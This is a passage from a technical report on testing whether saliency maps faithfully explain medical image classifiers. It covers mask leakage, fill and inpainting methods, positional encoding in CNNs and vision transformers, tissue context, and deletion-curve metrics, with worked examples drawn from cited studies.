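The breast MRI results come from one dataset and one architecture. The classifier's accuracy was only 0.57, though it did better at separating malignant samples from the rest, with an AUC of 0.81. Poolpol and colleagues argue that a map should be faithful to a weak model too. That is true by definition, but they leave open whether the methods would rank the same way on a stronger model. The ranking also depended on the measure. Gradient Attention Rollout was ahead of Grad-CAM over the first 30% of deletions (0.110 against 0.117), while Grad-CAM had the better insertion score (0.637 against 0.621). Attention masking is the more sensitive test because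 it gives a larger difference from random, but nobody knew which regions this model used, so Poolpol and colleagues can't confirm that the resulting ranking is correct.

### What an outline can reveal

In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) showed that the shape of a mask can reveal an image's class even when the pixels inside it are gone. Their argument uses mutual information, I(A; B), which is how much an observer learns about B from knowing A. It is zero if A and B are independent. I(A; B | D) is how much more an observer who already knows D learns about B from knowing A.

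Let C be the class, M the mask and x′ the image after the tester has removed and filled the masked pixels. The information about the class in x′ and M together is the same whichever of them the observer sees first:

I(x′; C) + I(M; C | x′) = I(M; C) + I(x′; C | M)

Rearranging gives the decomposition in the paper:

I(x′; C) = I(x′; C | M) + I(M; C) − I(M; C | x′)

The left side limits how accurately a classifier can identify the class from altered images. The first term on the right, the feature information, is what the remaining pixels add once the mask is known, and it is what the tester wants to measure. The second term, the mask information, is what the outline alone reveals. The last term, which Rong and colleagues call the mitigator, is what the mask adds once the altered image is known.

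A fixed fill reduces the mitigator to zero. If every removed pixel has the same unusual value, an observer can work out the mask from the altered image, so being given the mask separately adds no information. All of the information in the mask then counts toward the result.

The paper illustrates this with the task of identifying whether an object is on the left or right of an image. A good saliency map highlights the object, so the tester removes it. The two classes are equally common, so the class carries 1 bit of information. The remaining background doesn't reveal the side, so the feature information is 0. The position of the hole reveals it completely, so the mask information is 1 bit. With a black fill, the mitigator is 0 and the total is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1 bit. A classifier trained on these images could be perfectly accurate, and the tester would wrongly conclude that the map had missed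 the object. If the fill matched the background so well that the hole was undetectable, the mitigator would be 1 bit and the total would be 0 + 1 − 1 = 0.

Rong and colleagues measured the leak on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes, by training a network on the black-and-white masks alone. With masks from one version of Integrated Gradients, the network reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% for a network given the full photographs. Another small network learned to identify the pixels that had been replaced with a fixed value, with almost no errors.

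The argument applies most directly to tests that train a new classifier on the altered images, because that classifier can learn which labels the outlines go with. A classifier already in use at a hospital has not been trained on these images, so an outline affects its output only if the outline resembles something the classifier already responds to, such as the silhouette of a mass.

### Filling holes from their neighbors

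To make the hole harder to find, Rong and colleagues proposed noisy linear imputation, which estimates each missing pixel from the pixels around it:

1. For each removed pixel, write an equation that sets it equal to a weighted average of its eight neighbors. The four direct neighbors have a weight of 1/6 each and the four diagonal ones 1/12 each, which adds up to 1.
2. Insert the known values of neighbors that are still in the image. Neighbors that are also missing stay in the equation as unknowns.
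3. Solve all the equations together.
4. Add random noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, so that a network can't recognize the fill by its exact averages.

For example, suppose two missing pixels, a and b, sit side by side. The known pixels in a's column and to its left have a brightness of 0.3, and those in b's column and to its right have a brightness of 0.6. Solving the equations a = 0.30 + b/6 and b = 0.45 + a/6 gives a ≈ 0.39 and b ≈ 0.51, so the brightness changes gradually across the filled gap.

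Rong and colleagues combined this fill with a deletion test on the original classifier and called the result ROAD (Remove and Debias). To test ROAD, they ranked eight saliency methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. A good method should do well both times. With a fixed fill and no retraining, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.01, or almost no agreement. With noisy linear imputation, it rose to 0.58. This fill also brought the rankings with and without retraining close together, so the researchers consider retraining unnecessary.

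This fill is smooth apart from the noise, so a large hole in the lung becomes a patch without vessels. If the mask is too tight, the bright rim of the lesion stays in the image and the equations spread its brightness inward. For example, a hole surrounded by pixels with a brightness of 0.7 receives a fill of 0.7, which puts much of the lesion back. The mask therefore needs a margin wide enough to reach healthy tissue.

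### Skin lesions without the lesion

Two experiments on skin cancer show how much class information can remain in medical images after the lesion is gone. Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, used 2,594 close-up images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection of skin images. They trained networks to separate malignant from benign lesions and covered progressively more of each image:

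- In the first altered version, the pixels inside the lesion were black, but its silhouette and the surrounding skin remained.
- In the second, a black box covered the whole silhouette.
- In the third, the box was at least 250 × 250 pixels in an image of 299 × 299, or about 70% of the area. It was centered on the lesion, and larger lesions kept larger boxes.

They trained and tested a separate set of networks on each version. As a check, they also used completely black images, which gave the expected AUC of 0.50.

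Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), in *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?*, repeated the experiment with one change. They replaced everything outside the lesion with the average of all the training images, so every image had the same background, which helps separate the outline from the skin.

| What remains of the lesion | AUC, original skin | AUC, average background | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
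| Whole lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 | 0.048 |
| Black silhouette | 0.773 | 0.727 | 0.046 |
| Black box | 0.771 | 0.670 | 0.101 |
| Black box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 | 0.113 |

With the average background, only the silhouette differed between images, and the AUC was still 0.727. Replacing the silhouette with a box lowered the AUC to 0.670, because a box shows the lesion's position and approximate size but not the shape of its border. The largest box hid most differences in size and lowered the AUC to 0.598. The remaining signal could come from the lesion's position and from the few boxes that had to be larger.

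The original skin raised the AUC in every row, with the largest gain where the outline gave the least information. With the skin visible, covering the silhouette with a box made almost no difference (0.773 against 0.771), apparently because the networks could use the skin to make up for the missing border. The outline and the skin may contain some of the same information, so these differences do not measure separate contributions from each.

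Some of the information in the outline is medically legitimate, since dermatologists consider a lesion's size and the irregularity of its border. But Bissoto and colleagues point out that these photographs weren't taken in a way that keeps sizes comparable between images. The surrounding skin could contain real signs of disease or artifacts such as rulers, ink, hair, gel bubbles and dark corners. The researchers labeled seven such artifacts by hand, and each correlated only modestly with the diagnosis. They suspect that the networks combined several weak clues or used camera differences that people can't see.

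The pattern was similar when they trained on ISIC and tested on 872 images from a teaching atlas. For the largest box, the AUC was 0.715 with the original skin and 0.641 with the average background. So the clues were not specific to one collection, although the two collections may share the same biases.

Like the glaucoma results of Hemelings and colleagues, these AUCs come from networks trained on masked images, so they show only what information was available. Even so, covering a lesion doesn't remove all the evidence from an image. Sourget and colleagues put a box around the lungs to hide the outline, but the last two rows of the table suggest that even a large box leaves some information behind.

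### Blurring and blending

Blurring a region avoids a hard edge and keeps its average brightness, but it may not remove enough of the finding, since a hazy patch of pneumonia looks much the same after blurring. For skin lesions, Bissoto and colleagues warn that a blur can have little or no effect on the network's output, while a solid color can disrupt it.

In a move test, the pasted region also needs a smooth border at its destination. Poisson blending achieves this by keeping the changes in brightness inside the pasted region while forcing its outer pixels to match the new surroundings. Huo, Ourselin and Sparks (2024), in *Self-supervised Brain Lesion Generation for Effective Data Augmentation of Medical Images*, adapted it to three-dimensional brain scans. Inside the pasted region Ω, the software looks for the brightness f that minimizes

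∫_Ω |∇f − V|²

with f equal to the brain's own brightness on the border. Here ∇f is the rate at which the brightness changes from point to point, and V contains the changes that the result should imitate, taken from the lesion and the brain.

For example, suppose a row of pixels across a lesion and its surroundings has brightness values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6, and the tester pastes it into tissue with a brightness of 0.3. Blending that preserves the differences between neighbouring pixels gives 0.3, 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3. This removes the seam and keeps the lesion 0.3 brighter than its surroundings, but lowers its peak brightness from 0.9 to 0.6. The drop would change the output of a classifier that responds to absolute brightness, but not of one that responds to contrast. A tester who blends therefore has to count the drop as part of the edit. The repaste control described earlier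 won't reveal it, because the region already matches its surroundings in its original place.

The cut needs to include some tissue around the lesion for blending to work. If it contains only uniformly bright lesion, forcing its outer pixels to match the destination makes the whole lesion fade into the background. Huo and colleagues had a related problem because their software generated lesions on an empty background. This created a steep artificial step at the border, which ordinary Poisson blending copied into the brain. Their Soft Poisson Blending uses the lesion's gradients throughout the interior and takes the brain's gradients into account only at the border.

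They made these images to train networks that outline lesions. On a stroke dataset, their full method raised the Dice score for overlap with expert outlines from 0.50 to 0.60. The inserted lesions were therefore useful for training, but this doesn't show that a network responds to them as it does to real ones. The method even includes a training step that makes the network's internal features for real and synthetic lesions more similar.

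### Inpainting with healthy tissue

Inpainting replaces a region with content that a second network generates from the surrounding image. In *Interpreting Medical Image Classifiers by Optimization Based Counterfactual Impact Analysis*, Major, Lenis and colleagues (2020) applied it to mammograms. They chose it over blurring, noise and gray fills, which they argue can produce impossible anatomy or even signs of disease.

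Their inpainter uses partial convolutions, which calculate each new value only from pixels that are present. The next layer treats the filled positions as known, so the hole fills from the outside in. The researchers trained the inpainter only on healthy mammograms so that it would learn to produce healthy tissue. They tested it with a classifier that detects masses, using 334 mammograms with masses and 778 without.

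The classifier's AUC was 0.89 on the original images, 0.88 on average when the inpainter replaced healthy tissue, and 0.83 when it replaced tissue in masses. Replacing healthy tissue had almost no effect, so the inpainter passes a control that a black fill fails. However, the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. It would not change if inpainting shifted the log odds of every image by the same amount, so a tester should also report the shift for each image.

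An AUC of 0.83 is still high for a classifier that should have lost its main evidence. The inpainted areas may not have covered each mass completely, or the classifier may have used signs elsewhere in the breast. The healthy and abnormal mammograms could also have differed in some unrelated way.

Inpainting can add evidence as well as remove it, because healthy tissue is itself a reason for a negative result. In an invented example, a classifier gives a radiograph log odds of 3.0 with its nodule visible, 1.0 with the nodule's patches masked out of the attention calculation, and 0.2 with healthy lung inpainted over them. Inpainting lowers the output by 2.8, of which 2.0 comes from losing the nodule and 0.8 from adding healthy lung. The extra 0.8 is a fault if the question is how much evidence the nodule provided, but it belongs in the total if the question is how the output would differ if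 the patient had no nodule.

An inpainter that was also trained on diseased images can make the opposite error. If the rest of the image suggests disease, it may fill the hole with another lesion. Diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise, can produce more detailed fills, but those fills also depend on the training images. A tester can look for either error by inpainting the same area in images of healthy people and in unaffected parts of diseased images, then checking whether the classifier's output moves consistently in one direction.

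### Edits that people can't see

In positron emission tomography (PET), researchers have inserted lesions that a specialist could not tell from real ones. *LesionStudio* (Aghakhanolia, Fowler and colleagues, 2026) describes software that edits the scanner's raw data instead of the finished image. The software simulates the signals a lesion would have sent to the detectors, randomly deletes a matching share of the signals from the tissue the lesion replaces, and reconstructs the whole image. The inserted lesion goes through the same blurring and noise as its surroundings, so it has no pasted border.

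The researchers inserted 30 lesions into scans of eight patients with lymphoma. An experienced physician marked suspicious spots and rated on a five-point scale how likely each was to be synthetic. The physician found 26 of the inserted lesions and 29 real ones. The ratings distinguished inserted lesions from real ones about as well as guessing would (AUC 0.49).

A network might still be able to detect the insertions. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.34 to 0.64, so this physician may have had some ability to tell them apart, and other readers might do better. More importantly, the physician had not practiced on thousands of labeled examples, as a network could. The simulation relies on approximate models of the scanner, and small but consistent errors in those models could leave a pattern that no one would notice by eye. The study did not test any network on this task.

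Even if a separate network can detect the insertions, that does not show whether editing traces affect the diagnostic classifier in a move test. The detector might recognize edited images from faint patterns that do not affect the classifier, or it might miss a trace that does, if it was trained on too few examples. A more direct check is to remove a lesion, reinsert it in its original place by the same method, and compare the classifier's outputs for the edited and untouched scans. The two steps in LesionStudio could in principle be adapted for this by deleting the signals from a real lesion instead of those from healthy tissue. This would only work where researchers still have the raw scanner data, and most public collections contain only finished images.

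## Anatomical position and surrounding tissue

The main objection to moving regions in medical images is that a finding's location often helps define it. Moving a cat to the other side of a photograph doesn't change what it is, but identical white patches at the base and in the middle of a lung can point to different diseases. If a move changes the correct diagnosis, the classifier's output should change too.

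### Three findings and how a move affects them

Radiologists usually judge whether a heart is enlarged by dividing its greatest width on a frontal radiograph by the greatest inner width of the chest. In adults, they treat a ratio above 0.5 as a sign of enlargement. Suppose the heart is 15 cm wide and the chest 28 cm, which gives a ratio of 0.54, and a saliency map highlights a 2 cm strip along the heart's left edge. If the tester moves the strip 2 cm toward the midline and fills the gap with lung, the heart becomes 13 cm wide and the ratio falls to 0.46. The correct label is then "normal", and a sound model should lower its output. If the tester instead moves the whole heart to the top of the chest, both widths stay the same, but no patient has such a chest and the label no longer has a clear meaning.

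When a patient with a pleural effusion is upright, the fluid around the lung usually sinks to the bottom, fills the sharp angle between the diaphragm and the ribs, and forms a curved upper edge. If the tester moves this white area into the middle of the lung, it looks more like pneumonia or a mass. A sound model should then lower its output for effusion about as much as if the fluid had been removed, and it may raise its output for another finding. An exception is fluid trapped between two lobes of the lung, which can also look like a mass in the middle of the chest.

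A lung nodule is a rounded spot up to 3 cm across, surrounded by lung, and radiologists can recognize one almost anywhere in the lungs. The label "nodule" therefore stays correct after most moves within the lungs, and the classifier's output for that label should stay about the same if the nodule is equally visible in both places. An estimate of whether the nodule is cancerous could reasonably change, because cancer is somewhat more common in upper-lobe nodules.

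| Finding | Move | Correct label afterwards | Output of a sound model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged heart | Left edge moves 2 cm inward | Normal | Falls |
| Enlarged heart | Whole heart moves to the top of the chest | Unclear | No correct value |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid moves to the middle of the lung | Usually no effusion | Falls |
| Pleural effusion | Fluid moves to the base of the other lung, mirrored | Effusion | Stays about the same |
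| Lung nodule | Nodule moves elsewhere in the lungs | Nodule | Stays about the same |
| Lung nodule | Nodule moves over the shoulder | No lung nodule | Falls |

When fluid is moved to the middle of the lung, the classifier's score should fall sharply when the fluid is removed and not rise when it is pasted in. For a nodule moved within the lungs, the same result suggests that the classifier depends on the nodule's position or surroundings, or that the edit disturbed the classifier.

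### How convolutional networks encode position

A convolutional layer slides the same small filter across the whole image, so in principle it treats every position alike. But when the filter is centered on a border pixel, it extends past the image, and software usually fills the missing values with zeros. This zero padding lets a network encode position.

A network can give different outputs for the same bright pixel depending on where it is. Suppose a filter replaces each pixel in a row of five with its left neighbor, so that y_t = x_(t−1), and the network then takes the highest value in the row. If the only bright pixel is in position 1, it appears in the output at position 2, and the maximum is 1. If it is in position 5, the filter would shift it to position 6, outside the row, so the maximum is 0.

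*On Translation Invariance in CNNs* (Kayhan and van Gemert, 2020) demonstrated this effect with a network that had one convolutional layer and a single 5 × 5 filter. The network perfectly distinguished an image patch in the top left corner from an identical patch in the bottom right.

One experiment tested how far from the image border a network can still detect position, using small photographs placed in one of two opposite corners of a black square, with an increasingly wide black border around the square. ResNet-18 could still tell the two positions apart with a border of 128 pixels. No pixel in a standard 224 × 224 image is that far from the edge, since the maximum distance is 112 pixels. DenseNet-121 could also classify positions far from the border.

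Another of their experiments resembles a move test. The task was to decide whether a red block was to the left of a green one or the reverse, so the height of the blocks in the image was irrelevant. In the training images, however, one class was always near the top and the other near the bottom. The researchers then tested the networks on images with the same heights and on images with the heights reversed:

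| Treatment of the border | Accuracy, same heights | Accuracy, reversed heights |
|---|---|---|
| No padding | 100.0% | 0.2% |
| Zero padding | 99.8% | 8.4% |
| Circular padding, which copies pixels from the opposite edge | 73.7% | 73.7% |
| Full convolution, which applies every filter weight to every pixel | 89.7% | 89.7% |

Guessing would give 50%, so the 8.4% means the network with zero padding mostly followed height and ignored the order of the colors. A diagnostic network could learn a similar rule if a finding nearly always appears at one height in its training images. Kayhan and van Gemert add that a network should use location when location truly distinguishes the classes, as it does for effusion.

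Networks trained on ordinary photographs also encode position, even when no artificial task rewards it. In *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020) froze two such networks and trained a small added layer to predict each pixel's horizontal position from their internal features. The rank correlation between predicted and true positions was 0.742 for VGG16 and 0.933 for ResNet-152, but only 0.012 when the layer was given the image directly. ResNet-152's correlation was 0.987 even on black images, so the position information did not come from the image content.

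When the researchers removed the padding from VGG16, the correlation fell to 0.381. A follow-up, *Position, Padding and Predictions* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021), concluded that networks without padding do not encode position. That conflicts with the first row of the table, where the network without padding relied almost completely on height. Kayhan and van Gemert explain that without padding the center of the filter never reaches the outermost pixels, so some filter weights never apply to them. Removing the padding therefore does not reliably make a classifier ignore position.

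Many networks average each feature map over the whole image before the final layer. *Global Pooling, More than Meets the Eye* (Islam, Kowal and colleagues, 2021) showed that information about position can survive this averaging because different feature maps can respond to different parts of the image. For example, if one map responds to spots near the top and another to spots near the bottom, their averages still reveal where a spot was. The researchers put small photographs on a 7 × 7 grid and trained a network to name the occupied cell from these averages alone. Its accuracy was 100%, but fell to 21.4% when they randomly shuffled the order of the averages before a final layer. DenseNet-121 also averages its last feature maps, so a nodule may still have a different effect after it is moved.

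Padding can also make a network miss an object. In *Mind the Pad*, Alsallakh, Kokhlikyan and colleagues (2020) studied a traffic light detector that gave a clearly visible light a score of only 7%. The detector missed the light because it lay in a horizontal band where zero padding had distorted the feature maps. Shifting the whole scene up or down made the light detectable. When the researchers replaced the zeros with mirrored border values, the detector could also find lights within the band.

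The effect of padding also depends on image size. Networks such as ResNet shrink their feature maps in five steps, and with 224 × 224 images the padding at each step affects only the top and left sides. Adding one row and one column to the image makes the padding even. Retraining at 225 × 225 made the filters more symmetrical and raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.65% to 76.01%.

A classifier with a similar blind spot might miss a moved lesion even if the saliency map had correctly highlighted it. Alsallakh and colleagues expect border effects to matter less for classifying ordinary photographs, where the main object is usually away from the edge. In chest radiographs, though, the angles where fluid collects are often close to the bottom corners.

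Diagnostic networks may inherit these habits, because developers often start with a network pretrained on photographs. *Padding Aware Neurons* (2023) found that at least 1.5% to 3% of the filters in convolutional networks specialize in detecting padding, and says these filters probably persist when the network is adapted to a new task with its zero padding kept.

### Position embeddings in vision transformers

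A vision transformer needs explicit information about position, because its attention calculation treats the patches as an unordered set. The usual solution is to add a position embedding, a learned vector P_i for each location i, to the vector that represents the patch:

Y_i = Linear(X_i) + P_i

If a tester moves a patch from location 3 to location 40, the network receives the same patch vector with the position embedding P_40 added instead of P_3. *An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (2020), which introduced the vision transformer, found that models with position embeddings performed much better than models without them, but found little difference between several kinds of embedding.

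How much a trained model relies on position depends on its training data. Bruintjes and van Gemert (2025), in *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers*, measured this reliance with Position-SHAP, which extends SHAP to position embeddings. The measure is φ_P/(φ_P + φ_I), where φ_P is the SHAP value of the position embeddings and φ_I is that of the image. To check it, they made a dataset in which some classes always appeared in the same corner and others in a random corner. Position-SHAP was higher for the classes with a fixed corner (p < 0.01).

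Models classified satellite images, where the content can appear anywhere, better without position embeddings, but removing the embeddings made them much worse at reading only the middle digit in photographs of house numbers. Diagnostic tasks could also differ in how much they depend on position. Before moving a highlighted region, a tester could compute Position-SHAP to learn whether the classifier relies heavily on position, although the measure would not show whether that reliance was medically justified.

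Studies disagree about how well transformers tolerate shifts of the whole image. In *Reviving Shift Equivariance in Vision Transformers* (Ding, 2023), shifting images by a few pixels reduced the accuracy of a transformer called Twins from 80.57% to 62.40%. But *Improved Robustness of Vision Transformer via PreLayerNorm in Patch Embedding* (2021) reported only minor losses in both transformers and convolutional networks for shifts of up to 16 pixels. The studies used different models and tests, so testers need to measure the effect on their own classifier. Redesigning the network can reduce the problem. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) describes a transformer whose predictions stayed the same about 99% of the time when the image shifted by fractions of a pixel and wrapped around at the edges.

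Newer models still encode position in their features. DINOv2 and DINOv3 are large transformers that learn from unlabeled images, and developers can train a small classifier on their features without changing the transformer. In *What DINO saw*, Pawlowsky, Vamvakeros and colleagues (2026) tested such models on 100 microscope images of uniform materials, which have no natural top or bottom. A linear model could predict an image patch's position from DINOv2's features with an R² of about 0.8 or above, where 1 is perfect. DINOv3 also showed this positional bias, even though it encodes relative instead of absolute positions.

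The bias was much lower in several models trained with labels or captions, so it depends on the training method as well as the architecture. Another comparison, *INSID3* (2026), found a stronger bias in DINOv3 than in DINOv2. Both studies were able to reduce the bias, and Pawlowsky and colleagues did so by replacing the position encoding and briefly retraining the model.

These experiments show that the features contain information about position, but not that a given diagnostic classifier uses it. To test this, a tester can paste the same nodule at many places in the lungs and map the classifier's output, much as Alsallakh and colleagues did with traffic lights. The resulting map would combine the effects of position and surrounding tissue.

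### Evidence that surrounding tissue matters

Surrounding tissue can affect a classifier even when the label does not depend on it. *Does context matter in digital pathology?* (Tomaszewska, Sperkowski and Biecek, 2023) used 96 × 96 pixel tissue images that networks classify as normal or tumor. The label depends only on the central 32 × 32 pixels, so the 32-pixel frame around them is context.

The researchers tested six trained networks, two convolutional and four transformers, by covering the images with a black border that grew inward until only the center was visible. Recall, the share of tumor images that a network identifies, fell the most. It dropped from 0.80 to 0.40 for DenseNet-121 and from 0.84 to nearly 0 for a transformer called MoCo, which missed almost every tumor once the surroundings were hidden. Depending on the network, only 52% to 72% of images received the same prediction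 at every border width.

The predicted class of some images changed repeatedly as the border grew. Most of these images had probabilities close to 0.5, where a small disturbance is enough to change the prediction, but one began above 0.8. If the frame contains tumor cells and the center does not, a network may classify the image as tumor until the border hides those cells. Other networks may have needed the surrounding tissue for comparison.

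The black border itself is another possible cause. At its widest, it covers eight ninths of the image, and the study did not compare it with a frame of other tissue. The results therefore show that the networks were sensitive to what surrounded the center, but not how much of the loss came from missing tissue. Replacing the border with normal tissue from a similar slide would help separate the effect of the missing tissue from that of the border.

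In *Not Using the Car to See the Sidewalk*, Shetty, Schiele and Fritz (2018) tested a classifier that names all the objects in an ordinary photograph. They removed objects and filled the gaps with generated background to avoid leaving black areas. For each object, they compared the classifier's score for that object after removing it with the score after removing a neighboring object instead. In 34% of cases, removing some neighbor lowered the score more than removing the object did. For example, the classifier often failed to recognize a keyboard without a monitor nearby. Training the classifier on edited images with a penalty for this error reduced the figure to 25%.

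In a brain scan, it can be hard to separate the context from the disease at all. Le, Tran and Le (2026), in *Counterfactual Context Auditing for Glioma Segmentation Failure Detection Across MRI Datasets*, studied a segmentation model that outlines gliomas, a type of brain tumor. They used "context" to mean the average μ and standard deviation σ of each feature channel F over the scan, and treated the remaining pattern, (F − μ)/σ, as content. They then gave a scan the context of another scan, with values μ′ and σ′:

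F′ = σ′ · (F − μ)/σ + μ′

If the outline of the tumor changed a lot, the method flagged the original outline as possibly wrong. It identified failed outlines with an average AUC of 0.873, compared with 0.836 for a measure of the model's uncertainty.

The researchers also trained simple classifiers on the context to see what information it contained. The classifiers' balanced accuracy was 0.49 for identifying which hospital had made a scan (chance was 0.17) and 0.77 for identifying the tumor's grade, not far below the 0.82 obtained from the content. Replacing the context therefore changes information about both the scanner and the disease, which Le and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation.

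These averages cover the whole scan, including the tumor, so they don't isolate the tissue around a lesion. But they illustrate how disease can alter tissue well beyond the region a map highlights. A test that moves only that region may therefore leave some evidence behind and put the rest in surroundings that don't match it.

### Restricting the destinations

One answer to the objection is to move regions only to places where the same finding could occur. Researchers who paste lesions into scans to create training data already use similar rules.

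For kidney tumors on CT, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2022), in *Soft-CP*, required the pasted tumor T to overlap the kidney K by more than a set number of pixels and any existing tumor L by less than another:

|T ∩ K| > S₁ and |T ∩ L| < S₂

The placement rule lets a tumor bulge out of the kidney, as real ones do, but does not stop the part outside from covering the spine or bowel. Adding the pasted tumors to the training data raised the Dice score for tumor outlines from 0.64 to 0.75. The experiment compared methods of blending tumors into the image but not placement rules, so it doesn't show how much the placement rule helped.

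For brain lesions, Huo and colleagues used software to outline the white matter, then eroded the resulting mask by a distance e, keeping only the pixels more than e from its edge. They chose the lesion's center at random from the remaining pixels so that the lesion would not extend past the white matter. This works only if e is at least the lesion's radius.

Huo and colleagues note that where a lesion occurs depends on the disease, but their rule makes every position it allows equally likely. Multiple sclerosis lesions, for example, often cluster around the fluid-filled spaces in the brain. Strokes can damage the outer layer of the brain, which the rule excludes. A random position in the white matter may therefore be possible but unusual for the disease.

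A rule for moving lung nodules could combine both approaches. The tester could erode the lung outline by the radius of the cut, exclude positions that overlap the source or another lesion, and choose destinations with similar brightness and a similar amount of rib in front of them. The random control regions need the same rule.

### Mirrored positions and matched patients

For paired organs, a natural place to move the highlighted region is the mirrored position on the other side of the body. This keeps a nodule at the same height and about the same distance from the midline. The tester should also flip the cut region so that the side that faced the chest wall still does. In the chest, the match is only approximate because the heart lies mostly on the left and the liver raises the diaphragm on the right. The move is unsuitable if the other side already has the same disease.

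The network may also treat the two sides differently, for example because of uneven padding. Flipping the entire image and rerunning the classifier gives some indication of this, although flipping a radiograph also puts the heart on the wrong side.

Pasting the region into the same anatomical position in another patient's image changes only the surrounding tissue. The second patient should be similar in age, sex and body size, and shouldn't already have the finding. Both images should come from the same scanner and have the same beam direction, since the pasted region can carry traces of the scanner it came from.

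Combining the two methods helps separate position from surroundings. In this invented example, each figure is the output with the nodule minus the output with a patch of healthy lung in the same place, in log odds:

| Image | Original position | Mirrored position |
|---|---|---|
| Same patient | 2.2 | 2.0 |
| Matched patient | 1.1 | 0.9 |

Moving the nodule to the other side lowers its effect by 0.2, while moving it to another patient's image lowers it by 1.1. This classifier therefore depends much more on the rest of the image than on which side the nodule is on. For a fair comparison, the tester should measure the nodule's effect in its original position after reinserting it there with the same blending.

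### What a restricted test can show

If the nodule keeps most of its effect at several permitted destinations, the tester can conclude that the classifier responds to the nodule's appearance and not only to its original location. This supports the saliency map for that region if removing the nodule also has a large effect and the test includes suitable controls. If the nodule loses its effect in places where a radiologist would still recognize it, the map may still be faithful, but the classifier's use of the nodule depends on something else in the image.

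The relocation test can't be used for an enlarged heart, because the heart can't be moved to another plausible position. A better experiment would change the heart's width in small steps and check whether the classifier's output rises with the cardiothoracic ratio. For pleural effusion, the base of the other lung may be the only suitable destination, and a single result there could reflect something specific to that side.

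Restricting the destinations also makes it harder to find shortcuts based on position. In the COVID-19 study, moving the shoulders revealed a possible shortcut because it put normal anatomy at a height unusual for negative images. Allowing only typical positions would have excluded that edit. Testers can test destinations that are rare but anatomically possible as a separate set and report those results separately.

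## Deletion, insertion and retraining tests

Deleting a highlighted region avoids two of the three combined effects of moving it, because the tester doesn't have to find a plausible destination and the edit doesn't cover anything else in the image. The tester usually still has to fill the gap. The common deletion tests also create other problems, because they remove many regions one after another and reduce the outcome to a single number.

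### From pixel ranking to deletion curves

In 2015, Bach and colleagues tested saliency maps on black-and-white images by inverting the pixels in order of saliency and recording how the classifier's output changed. Samek and colleagues extended the test to color images in 2017 by giving small squares of pixels new values. Tomsett, Harborne and colleagues (2019), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Metrics*, give the formula for the resulting score, the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC). For one image it is

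AOPC = 1/(L + 1) · Σ_(k=1 to L) [f(x₀) − f(x_k)]

where f is the probability of the predicted class, x₀ is the original image, x_k is the image after k removals and L is the number of removals. The tester then averages the score over all images. In the invented deletion example from the start of the report, the map's order lowered the probability from 0.90 to 0.60, 0.35, 0.20, 0.10 and 0.05. The five falls from the starting value add up to 3.20, so the AOPC is 3.20/6 = 0.53. The random order gives 2.10/6 = 0.35.

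The tester can also remove the least salient pixels first. If the map is good, the probability should stay high for as long as possible. With the same fill, this deletion curve is the insertion curve from *RISE* read backward, because adding the top 20% of pixels to a filled image produces the same picture as removing the bottom 80% from the original.

Which saliency method scores best in a deletion test can depend on how many pixels are removed. *Explaining Deep Neural Networks and Beyond* (2020), a review, compared three methods on two networks and filled the removed pixels by simple inpainting. With Integrated Gradients, the output fell fastest at first but then leveled off, so a short test would favor that method more than a long one. The review connects this pattern with adversarial examples, small changes that mislead a network without removing what a person would recognize as the object.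 A steep early fall can therefore mean that the map found pixels that easily disturb the network rather than the evidence the network normally uses.

### Known weaknesses of the curves

A deletion test removes pixels cumulatively, from highest ranked to lowest, so it removes the lowest-ranked pixels from an image that is already almost empty. Wu and colleagues give the example of a photograph of an elephant whose map ranks the body highest and the sky lowest. The deletion curve cannot show whether the sky matters less than the body, because the test never removes the sky from an otherwise intact photograph. The curves also depend only on the order of the pixels, so a map that scores two regions 0.51 and 0.49 gets the same result as one that scores them 0.99 and 0.01.

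A classifier's output can also fall because the altered images are unlike those it was trained on. *A Unified Study of Machine Learning Explanation Evaluation Metrics* (2022) attributes the falling curve to both the loss of information in the removed pixels and the isolation of the pixels that remain. This isolation can occur with any order of removal, even a random one.

Changing the scoring procedure can change a map's score. *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI* (2021) reports a deletion area of 0.411 for *RISE* maps on one network, and 0.256 under a modified test meant to reduce the effect of unfamiliar images. The difference comes from the procedure rather than the maps, so readers cannot compare deletion scores from studies that used different procedures.

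A fill can also hide too little. *Interpretable Representations in Explainable AI* (2020) compared eight ways of coloring hidden segments and found that filling each segment with its own average color concealed less from the model than using one color for all of them, especially when the segments were small and uniform. A hazy patch of pneumonia could therefore remain visible to the model after this kind of fill, as it can after blurring.

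### Removing one group at a time

The Salience-guided Faithfulness Coefficient (SaCo), described earlier, avoids cumulative removal by replacing each group of pixels separately. Wu and colleagues, who developed the test, report that commonly used scores fail to distinguish some leading saliency methods from random maps, but that SaCo can.

SaCo's average rank correlation with each of four older scores was between 0.18 and 0.22, where 1 means complete agreement. The older scores correlated with one another at 0.48 on average. These results show that SaCo measures something different from the older scores, but they don't show that it is more accurate. Even 0.48 is low for scores that all summarize the effects of removing pixels in order of saliency.

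SaCo can miss redundant evidence that cumulative removal would find, because it removes each group separately. The earlier classifier, which outputs the highest patch score, shows this when two nodules each score 3.0 and the other patches score −1.0. One map puts both nodules in its top group. Another puts one nodule in a middle group and the other in the bottom group. For the second map, removing any single group leaves the output at 3.0, so all the effects are equal. SaCo counts ties as agreement and gives this map a coefficient of 1, the same as the good map. A deletion curve separates the two maps, because the output falls at the first step for the good map and only at the last step for the other. Exact ties are rare in real networks, but when redundancy makes every effect small, tiny differences will determine the coefficient.

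### Whether the scores agree with themselves

Tomsett and colleagues borrowed their approach from psychological testing, where researchers ask whether a questionnaire gives consistent results before they ask what it measures. In their version, each image acts as a judge who ranks the saliency methods. Krippendorff's alpha measures how well the judges agree:

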